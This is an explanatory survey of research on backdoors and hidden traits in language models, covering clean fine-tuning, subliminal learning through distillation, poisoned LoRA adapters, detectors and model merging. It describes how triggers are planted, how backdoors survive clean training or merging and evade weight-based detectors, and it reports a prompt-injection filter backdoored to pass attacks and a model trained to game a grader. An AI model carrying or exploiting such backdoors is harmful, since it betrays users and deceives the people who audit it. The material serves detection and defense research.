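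Rerouting complicates testing because someone who checks only for the original harmful action would conclude that the backdoor was gone, although the model still responds to its trigger. Training away the second backdoor usually removed the first as well, with the first falling below 5% success in 35 of 40 runs. Models that began with several backdoors were harder to clean, as the second backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in the internal activity of a model that behaved normally again.

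### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

All of these experiments start with a working backdoor and then apply clean training. A developer may instead mix clean and poisoned data in a single run, for instance by adding their own examples to a downloaded dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the clean examples can then strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it.

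In the main test, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote them in reply to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

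Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of steps on the poison alone produced no German. The effect also occurs without data from another model. In another test, the poison was 600 training examples with archaic bird names as answers. After training on these alone, at most 10% of answers to Michael imitated a person from the nineteenth century. With 20,000 examples of current bird names added, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 72%.

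The explanation they propose is that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name, so the model can attribute the trait to the task, and it then shows nothing in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule this out and leave the name as the only explanation. Their simple statistical model gives the share L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

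L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how readily the model links the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. For illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 clean examples. If q is 0, clean data has no effect. Similarly, in the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instruction data brought the rate back to 0%.

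A developer who tests a downloaded dataset by training on it alone could therefore find nothing and still end up with a backdoor after mixing the dataset with similar data. But the language experiments used two small models and data built for the purpose, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the trait. The experiments also do not show that later clean fine-tuning would strengthen a backdoor that a model already has.

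### Refusals can be lost

A child model can also lack safeguards its parent had. Zhe and colleagues describe safety training as mostly suppressing harmful capabilities acquired in pretraining, not removing them. Fine-tuning that weakens the suppression can therefore make those capabilities accessible again.

Ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's refusals by accident. It consists largely of requests followed by helpful answers, so it rewards compliance and may contain no refusals. It is less likely to remove a backdoor, because clean data never includes the trigger.

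How much of its safety training a model loses depends on how it is fine-tuned. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that LoRA fine-tuning could efficiently undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B when that was the goal. Training on narrow but harmful data can also have broad effects. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on risky financial advice also gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. By contrast, the fine-tuned models in *One Leak Away* kept nearly all their refusals of plain harmful requests. Tan and colleagues trained them with a single pass through each dataset and a small step size, so their result does not rule out losses under heavier training.

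Lost refusals are easy to look for, because a tester can put the same harmful requests to parent and child and compare the answers without having to guess a secret trigger. The test can still miss behavior that depends on context. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on data in which a fifth of the examples showed it gaming a grading system, each under a prompt that asked it to. Under that prompt, 16% of its answers to general questions were harmful or hostile, compared with under 5% under an ordinary assistant prompt, which was about the same as before training.

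### What clean fine-tuning can be trusted to remove

Clean fine-tuning often removes most of a backdoor that was not designed to survive it, especially when the new data resembles the task in which the backdoor was planted. A low success rate can still be dangerous if the trigger appears often. If the backdoor works 7% of the time, an agent that encounters the trigger in 20 separate tasks has about a 77% chance of carrying out the attack at least once (1 − 0.93²⁰, if the tasks are independent).

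Clean fine-tuning offers much less protection against an attacker who planned for it, and a developer usually cannot tell which kind of backdoor a model has. Developers do not know the trigger, so they cannot measure the backdoor's success rate before and after fine-tuning. Good performance on the new task is little evidence that the backdoor is gone, as the news-sorting model shows. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also leaves most of the parent model's weakness to jailbreaks in place and may remove refusals that the developer wanted to keep.

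The legal publisher's clean data therefore doesn't guarantee that Tamarack-Law is free of any flaws or backdoors that were in Tamarack. If the law office fine-tuned its own copy of Tamarack-Counsel on court judgments, it might well weaken a crude backdoor planted by the anonymous maker of Tamarack-Chat, but it could not certify the result as clean.

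## Traits passed on through generated training data

The law office could compare its file with every model in the Tamarack family and still miss an ancestor, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student copies none of the teacher's weights, but it can still pick up traits unrelated to the text it trains on, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues relied on this effect when they used lists of numbers to make a model answer in German.

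### The original experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which later studies have mostly followed:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as cats, and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short sequences of random numbers.
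3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers take a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, and fine-tune it on the remaining replies. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

Feng's forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026) reports that the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct names the cat about 1% of the time. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a fuller follow-up study, reports that a student model trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats named the cat 87% of the time.

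Cloud and colleagues also tried students built on a different base model than the teacher's. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint of owls, any capable model should have been able to learn from it.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated everyday instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student from the same base, trained on the remaining data, improved from 27% to 44% accuracy at counting letters, and to 60% when both models' adapters changed only the attention layers. A student built on Nemotron, an unrelated model, scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it reached 81% when trained on letter counting directly.

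Teacher models also passed on a backdoor, which was to answer in French when a question contained a female name. Their students, trained on number sequences the teachers wrote, answered in French 23.5% of the time when a female name appeared and never when a male name did. These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone. With only the numbers, the rate peaked at 17%, and reaching it took 50 times as much data. In a third experiment, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game raised its students' rate of attempted cheating from 11% to 58%, again through numbers.

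A student does not always acquire the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers in each category, such as colors or cities. In 75% of cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher favored. For instance, a teacher that favored emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known flaw could therefore miss a related one.

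### The argument from shared initialization

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point should help. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and that fine-tuning has since changed the teacher's by a small amount, ΔW_T. For a given input, let J be the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J ΔW_T. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

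ΔW_S = η Jᵀ J ΔW_T

where η is again the step size. Multiplying the two weight changes together gives

ΔW_T · ΔW_S = η ‖J ΔW_T‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's change and usually move partly along it. This holds for any input, including random numbers. It does not hold if the two models started from different weights, because the gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between them and their weights do not correspond, as in merging.

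Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment that shows the effect in a small image network. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits but also has three spare outputs that are not trained. A student with the same initial weights learns to classify digits even though it is trained only to match the spare outputs on images of pure noise.

The proof covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher in the cat experiment is the original model with a system prompt, so its weights are unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar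 vector itself. Undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the acquired behavior. The vector also affects which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. Steering OLMo, another open model, with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model prompted to love cats or given a similar prompt.

### Transfer between unrelated models

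The proof shows that a shared starting point is enough for some transfer under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. The claim that it is necessary was based on failed attempts with different base models, and a study from October 2026 contradicts it.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, for which they could vary one part of pretraining at a time. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that favored the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students.

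| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initialization and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
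| Pythia of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so the transfer can work even when teacher and student differ in initialization, data order, corpus, size or architecture. But the effect is usually much weaker between different models. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical gain is even smaller. A few pairs did much better, with a gain of up to 61 points between Pythia models that differed in both initialization and data order. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

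Tang and colleagues discovered that some published Pythia variants had started from the same initial weights, though they were supposed to have started from different ones, so they had to train two new models to run the test. Even when models are carefully documented, researchers can be wrong about which ones are independent.

Larger models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The failure with Nemotron is compatible with such a weak effect, which may be too small to detect, especially for a skill.

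Traits transfer between model families more easily through ordinary text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports this for preferences such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, and *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports it for positive sentiment toward Catholicism and New York City. This may be because the text contains clues that the filter missed. In the *Phantom Transfer* data on Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one example in 200. When they generated new data and filtered it with a different model, students with the smallest adapters named Catholicism about half as often.

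The same doubt applies to another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, in which the students wrote text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, but the teacher's probabilities included animal names even though the text did not. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names eliminated almost all transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one. A student with access to a teacher's probabilities may therefore learn a preference that is not really hidden.

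### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA training. In their experiments with Qwen, the effect was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank (8 for a preference for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found that fully fine-tuned students did not pick up the preference in three models, but they treated this as a clue to how subliminal learning works.

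Feng and colleagues attributed the peak at intermediate ranks to the step size. Nief and colleagues had used the same step size for every rank, but low-rank adapters need larger steps in their setup. When the step size was tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples produced only 3% cat answers, but with 500,000 examples it transferred the preference strongly. A preference for dogs needed a million examples. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia, so transfer does not require LoRA.

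LoRA makes transfer much easier. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many free weights can memorize a small dataset, whereas a restricted one must fit the data with a simpler change, such as adopting the teacher's preference. Consistent with this, a student with a rank-128 adapter trained on 10,000 examples never named the cat, but with a penalty on large weights it did so 78% of the time. The French backdoor still did not pass to fully fine-tuned students in their experiments, which used about 91,000 sequences. That is limited reassurance for developers, because commercial distillation datasets can be far larger.

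Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only when the student's system prompt matches the one used in training, and this finding has held up better. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with Qwen's default prompt and 13% with an empty one, close to the original model's 9%.

### How a trait fades over ten generations

A student model can become the teacher for the next one. In September 2026, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026). They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those numbers, had it write the numbers for the next copy, and so on. They ran this chain three times, training a new first teacher each time.

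The three initial teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value per generation, and more slowly toward the end. Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

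These figures are not typical rates of decay. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the numbers-only filter. Another teacher trained the same way wrote so much text that the filter removed nearly all its output, and the trait did not transfer. No one has run the same test with a harmful trait or a backdoor.

The researchers also measured the trait inside the models. They recorded how training for owls had shifted each first teacher's internal activity, then checked how far later models had shifted in the same direction. By the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% of the teacher's, while owl answers had fallen to 21%.

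The gap was wider when Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt. The three tenth-generation students gave no owl answers out of 180, but the internal measure stayed positive for every question. Those positive readings alone are weak evidence, because some unrelated directions gave them too. They therefore took the average difference in internal activity between each tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activity. With the system prompt still absent, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. The same procedure with students from the failed line produced no mentions of owls.

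A model may thus still have a trait it no longer expresses, and a change of prompt can bring the trait back. Feng's post gives another example of a trait that tests can miss. During one training run, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the word did not appear in sampled answers for about a thousand steps. No one has tested whether a student can pass on a trait it does not show.

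### Ancestors that a weight comparison misses

Suppose the anonymous maker of Tamarack-Chat trained its adapter on friendly conversations generated by another fine-tune of Tamarack, whose owner has since deleted it. Traits would pass on most easily in this case, because the teacher and student share a base model and the student is a LoRA adapter. If the law office obtained Tamarack-Chat and subtracted Tamarack's weights, it would correctly conclude that Tamarack-Chat was a LoRA fine-tune of Tamarack, but it would find no sign of the deleted teacher.

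The model card might not identify the teacher either. Its `base_model` entry gives the source of the weights, and none of the hub's four relations describes a teacher. Weight-based tests of ancestry likewise trace only the weights, so they count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two started from separate random weights.

The student's weights may still reveal the trait itself. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the difference between its weights and those of its base model, without access to the teacher or the training data. But the trait doesn't identify the teacher, because many different teachers could have taught it.

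Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. Most of these experiments used a single teacher and a simple preference, while real datasets may mix the output of many models with human writing. To find such an ancestor, the law office would need to know which models wrote the training data for each model in its file's lineage, which it might not be able to work out from reading the data.

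## Hidden behavior in LoRA adapters and its detection in weight changes

The anonymous maker of Tamarack-Chat merged a LoRA adapter into a full-size model before uploading it, but many people upload the adapter alone. For Llama-2-7B, an adapter is about 10 MB and the full model is 14 GB (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*). Users can try dozens of adapters on one base model, or load several together in combinations that none of the makers tested.

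*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that adapters are a better vehicle for a backdoor than full models. Few people would download a stranger's language model when well-known companies offer tested ones, but an adapter that makes a well-known model better at medical questions is tempting. The base model is unchanged, so a user who checks its files will find nothing wrong. In May 2025 the team counted 4,543 adapters on Hugging Face for four popular language models, and 95% of the adapters used LoRA.

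### Useful adapters with a backdoor added

The attacker in *LoRATK* trains one adapter that contains only a backdoor, then combines it with other people's task-specific adapters. This takes only arithmetic on the weights, so one round of training can contaminate any number of useful adapters. The planted behaviors were complying with harmful requests, refusing ordinary ones and giving hostile answers.

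The table shows results for the version that Liu and colleagues recommend as the most reliable. All figures are percentages.

| Base model and task | Score with useful adapter | Score after adding backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense questions | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6 |
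| Mistral-7B, commonsense questions | 86.2 | 85.7 | 72.6 |
| Mistral-7B, medical questions | 60.0 | 57.5 | 99.4 |
| Mistral-7B, programming | 34.3 | 26.3 | 99.4 |

The Llama tests put one of three trigger phrases into each prompt and the Mistral tests used all three at once, so the two models' results are not directly comparable. Each experiment ran only once. Programming performance dropped noticeably, but a user would see this only by comparing the adapter with the original it was copied from. On commonsense questions, Llama without any adapter scored 70.4%, so the contaminated adapter would still look like a clear improvement.

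Combining adapters can also weaken a backdoor. When the backdoor adapter and the useful one changed the same layers and the team merged them by the simplest method, attack success on Llama averaged 55%, ranging from 34% to 97% depending on which layers those were. Mixing downloaded adapters might therefore disable a backdoor by luck, but it isn't a reliable defense.

Most of the backdoor was in the adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, rather than in its changes to the attention layers. In the 2024 study, removing the feed-forward part of a mathematics adapter cut one attack's success rate from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the mathematics score. This could be a crude defense, but the adapter had raised the score by only about 2.5 points, and a more capable adapter might lose much of its skill.

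Other defenses did worse. Merging the contaminated adapter with one trained for safety lowered attack success from 99.6% to 90.6% on the medical task and to 98.5% on programming. A hub could reject adapters that change an unusual combination of layers. This would catch the simplest effective version of the attack, but not the version in the table, which changes a common combination.

### Image adapters

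A popular adapter on Civitai can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, according to *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's attack, someone publishes an adapter that draws a certain object or style well but changes its output when the prompt contains a trigger, which is an ordinary adjective. In one example, the adapter draws a car when asked for a "car" but a cat when asked for a "cool car". A real attacker could substitute advertising or propaganda for the cat, and users would set it off without knowing that a trigger exists.

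Simply training an adapter on mislabeled images produced an attack that succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Because the two phrases mean almost the same thing to the model, it is hard for a low-rank change to give them very different results. *JailbreakLoRA* describes similar interference between harmful and useful objectives in adapters for language models. Lyu and colleagues got around the problem in Stable Diffusion by training the adapter to treat the trigger as another name for the target image, which raised success to 99.8% and 99.6%. A standard measure of how well images match ordinary prompts fell only slightly, from 32.4 to 31.4 on the smaller model and from 32.6 to 32.0 on the larger one.

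The Stable Diffusion 1.5 attack adapter had 28 million parameters, compared with 11 million for the harmless one. But size alone is weak evidence of an attack, since it depends on the rank and layers the adapter's maker chooses.

### Reading an adapter without running it

An adapter file contains a weight change, BA, so anyone can examine the change without running the model or guessing the trigger. The simplest measurement is the change's overall size, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA.

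Singular values describe the shape of the change. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part responds to one pattern, v, in the model's internal activity and adds another pattern, u, to the layer's output. The singular value σ is the strength of that part, and the norm equals √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). Suppose one rank-4 adapter has singular values of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and another has four values of 3. Both have a norm of 6, but the largest value makes up half of the sum of the singular values in the first adapter and a quarter in the second. A backdoor is often a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it might show up as one unusually strong part.

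Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. They computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the norm, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly the strength is spread) and the kurtosis of the entries (how extreme the outliers are). A simple statistical classifier then turned these 20 numbers into a score.

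They trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The detectors made no errors on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model. The most informative measurement was the largest value's share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a different signature. The adapters in the study turned a language model into a filter for prompt injections, text meant to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The backdoor made the filter label injections harmless if they began with a reference to a particular internet standard. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that always worked, while accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as for a clean adapter.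 On the 7-billion-weight version, 15 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work 96% of the time.

Lelle computed the norm of each adapter's change to each of 196 weight matrices, adjusted for matrix size, and measured how much the norms varied within an adapter. On the smaller Qwen model, all 30 poisoned adapters had more variation than all four clean ones, although the closest pair differed by only about 1%. Measures of how concentrated the singular values were did little better than guessing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had instead found concentration more informative than the norm. The two studies measured different layers and planted different behaviors, so both results may hold for the adapters tested, but neither study has found a general signature of a backdoor.

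### Testing behavior instead

Lelle also tested the adapters' behavior by putting candidate phrases in front of known injections and recording how often each phrase made the filter call them harmless. The two summary statistics are the average rate over all phrases and the gap between that average and the rate for the most effective phrase.

The table compares this with the weight test. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

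| Setting | Behavioral test | Weight test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, with phrases similar to the trigger | AUC 1.00 | AUC 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, without such phrases | AUC 0.91 to 0.93 | AUC 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with similar phrases | 6 of 6 poisoned flagged, 1 of 1 clean passed | AUC 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with similar phrases | 3 of 3 poisoned flagged, 1 of 1 clean passed | AUC 0.56 |

The weight test failed on the larger Qwen model because the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, affected the score more than the poison did. The best of 19 weight measurements caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a cutoff that passed all four clean ones. On Llama, other measurements separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, but a defender would not know in advance which to use. Even on the smaller Qwen model, the cutoff for rank-16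 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

The behavioral test worked on other models without adjustment, but it needs phrases close to the trigger, and it is hard to predict which phrases are close enough. With enough poisoned training data, the smaller Qwen model responded to references to any standard in the same series 96% of the time, but to similar references to other standards only 17% of the time. Llama, trained on the same poisoned data, responded mainly to the word "per" at the start of the trigger. Lelle then planted a longer trigger that claimed an administrator's permission. When the test included no phrases resembling this trigger, the gap statistic did not separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, and the average clearly flagged only two of three poisoned adapters.

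### How far to trust the perfect scores

Lelle's perfect weight score is unlikely to be luck. A measurement unrelated to poisoning would have about a 1 in 46,000 chance of ranking all four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones. But the result gives little information about false alarms, because the cutoff was the highest score among only four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding that cutoff.

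The larger study leaves less doubt about the false-alarm rate, but still too much for screening a whole hub. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Liu and colleagues got more than 36,000 results from a search for "LoRA" on Hugging Face. If 1 in 1,000 of these were poisoned, a detector that caught every poisoned adapter but had a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 36 poisoned adapters and about 360 clean ones.

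Another problem is that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector on attacks that resembled the training attacks, with the same two types of trigger and the same poisoning rates. The detector also examines only attention matrices. Some *LoRATK* adapters carry the backdoor entirely in the feed-forward layers and keep the useful adapter's attention matrices, so the detector would probably miss them.

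*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows how badly a detector can fail on an unfamiliar attack. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some by training the model to prefer the worse of two answers. A classifier perfectly separated altered adapters from healthy ones on a test set of 11. Paul then trained a classifier on the healthy and preference-trained adapters and applied it to adapters whose weights he had constructed directly, without training. It rated all of these as healthier than every preference-trained adapter, for an AUC of 0.

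That failure is partly artificial, since the constructed adapters produced only gibberish and no attacker would publish them. The classifier with the perfect score may have detected how the adapters were made rather than whether they were harmful, because the healthy ones came from ordinary fine-tuning and the altered ones from other methods. Paul's behavioral results are more informative. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones, and compliance generally rose with longer training. Across 24 adapters, the weight-based score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance.

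None of these three studies tested an adapter trained to evade the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to spread the malicious change over more matrices or singular values, though this might weaken the backdoor. An earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024), by Sun, Cong and colleagues, reportedly withstood several adaptive attacks and worked on ranks and backdoors that were not in its training data. Its classifier takes the adapter's parameters as input instead of a few summary statistics. It would be worth testing on the adapters where the later methods failed.

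### Subtracting the base model from a full fine-tune

For a full fine-tune, an auditor must first subtract the parent's weights to get the weight change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to split this change into components. A full fine-tune produces far more components than a LoRA adapter, so the method keeps only the 20 strongest from each of two matrices per layer. Each component's output vector, u, is a direction in the model's activations that fine-tuning strengthened or changed.

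The monitor runs while people use the model. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest match with the model's internal activity during ordinary conversations. It flags any conversation that falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it. False alarms become rarer over time. Among n similar conversations, each is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest match for a given direction, so the chance that the newest one falls outside the earlier range on any of t directions is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% after 256,000 conversations.

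Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In each, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations in eight combinations and 67% in the ninth, with false-alarm rates below 1%. The researchers attribute the 67% result to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal range. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with different words. On five models with backdoors planted through human feedback, the method caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while BEAT, a detector that does not use the weights, caught at most 32% at a 2% false-alarm rate.

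The same directions can show what a developer emphasized in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had another AI model describe the conversations that matched each direction most and least. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. When they gave each model 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Only Qwen had directions for political content, mostly Chinese political essays. All three had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and OLMo's public training data did contain such prompts.

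Failing to find a direction for a behavior is weaker evidence than finding one. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no direction reflected it. The method also can't detect a behavior that never occurs in the conversations, so an audit before release will miss a backdoor unless the conversations happen to include its trigger.

### Why the comparison needs the right parent

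These results depend on subtracting the right model. Suppose a base model W₀ has a child W₁, which has a child W₂. Then:

W₂ − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁)

Subtracting the immediate parent, W₁, from W₂ isolates the last step, but any backdoor that W₂ inherited unchanged from W₁ cancels out. Subtracting W₀ instead keeps the backdoor but mixes it with every other change since, so it may no longer be among the 20 strongest parts of the difference. An auditor therefore needs to know the whole line of ancestors, not just the name on the model card. Methods exist for identifying an unknown parent, but if the auditor subtracts an unrelated model, the difference carries no information about fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan also analyzed models' weights without subtracting anything, and detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

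A separate adapter file already contains the weight change, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights to find it. The detectors still need the right base model, because their cutoffs apply only to the model and adapter rank they were calibrated for.

With a complete lineage, the law office could even reconstruct the deleted adapter in Tamarack-Chat. Tamarack-Counsel is the average of Tamarack-Law and Tamarack-Chat, so its difference from Tamarack is half of each model's weight change. The office can compute the change in Tamarack-Law, subtract half of it, and double what remains:

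ΔW_Chat = 2 × (W_Counsel − W_Tamarack − ½ΔW_Law)

For the weight in the earlier example, this gives 2 × (0.53 − 0.50 − 0.05) = −0.04, which is the change the adapter made. But the office has only the 4-bit copy, where the same weight is 0.50, so the formula gives −0.10. To recover the adapter's change, the office would need the hobbyist's full-precision merge and the correct proportions. It would also need to train enough clean adapters on Tamarack to know what a normal one looks like.

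## What merging passes on, dilutes or creates

If Tamarack-Chat had a backdoor, Tamarack-Counsel contains half of the weight change that created it. Whether half is enough for the backdoor to work depends on how the attacker built it. A merge can also be unsafe when both parents seemed safe.

### A backdoor as part of the weight change

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treat a backdoor as a weight change in its own right. They fine-tune a model twice on the same task, with and without the backdoor, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. Call the result B, and call the useful part of the fine-tuning T. The attacker's model then differs from the base model by T + B, and a merge with other models gives:

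merged weights = W + λ₁(T + B) + λ₂ΔW₂ + λ₃ΔW₃ + …

Merging multiplies the backdoor by λ₁, the weight given to the backdoored model. Task arithmetic often uses a weight of 0.3 for every model, and averaging ten models gives each a weight of 0.1, so the backdoor may become too weak to work.

The backdoor may also survive merging. The other models' training data never included the trigger, and weight changes for different tasks point in almost unrelated directions. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between these changes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Adding the other changes therefore leaves λ₁B nearly intact, and the backdoor can survive the scaling if the attacker makes B large enough at the start.

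A merged model can have a flaw that no parent shows. A model's behavior does not change in proportion to changes in its weights, so weight changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

### Why an ordinary backdoor fades

Zhang and colleagues designed the first backdoor attack aimed specifically at merging. In their scenario, the attacker publishes one fine-tuned image classifier, and a stranger merges it with five clean ones trained for other tasks. The attacker knows the base model but not the other five models, the merge method or the coefficients.

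The first test used BadNets, a standard backdoor in which a small patch on an image makes the model choose the attacker's label. The backdoor worked on every triggered image before the merge and on 5% afterward. With four other merge methods, it worked on between 1% and 4%.

Few of the attacks succeeded at a coefficient of 0.3, not the roughly 30% one might have expected. The model's internal activity shows why. At full strength, the patch moves the model's representation of every image into a tight cluster that the model labels as the attacker's class. As the coefficient falls, each representation drifts back toward the position the image's real content would give it, and most have left the attacker's class well before the coefficient reaches zero.

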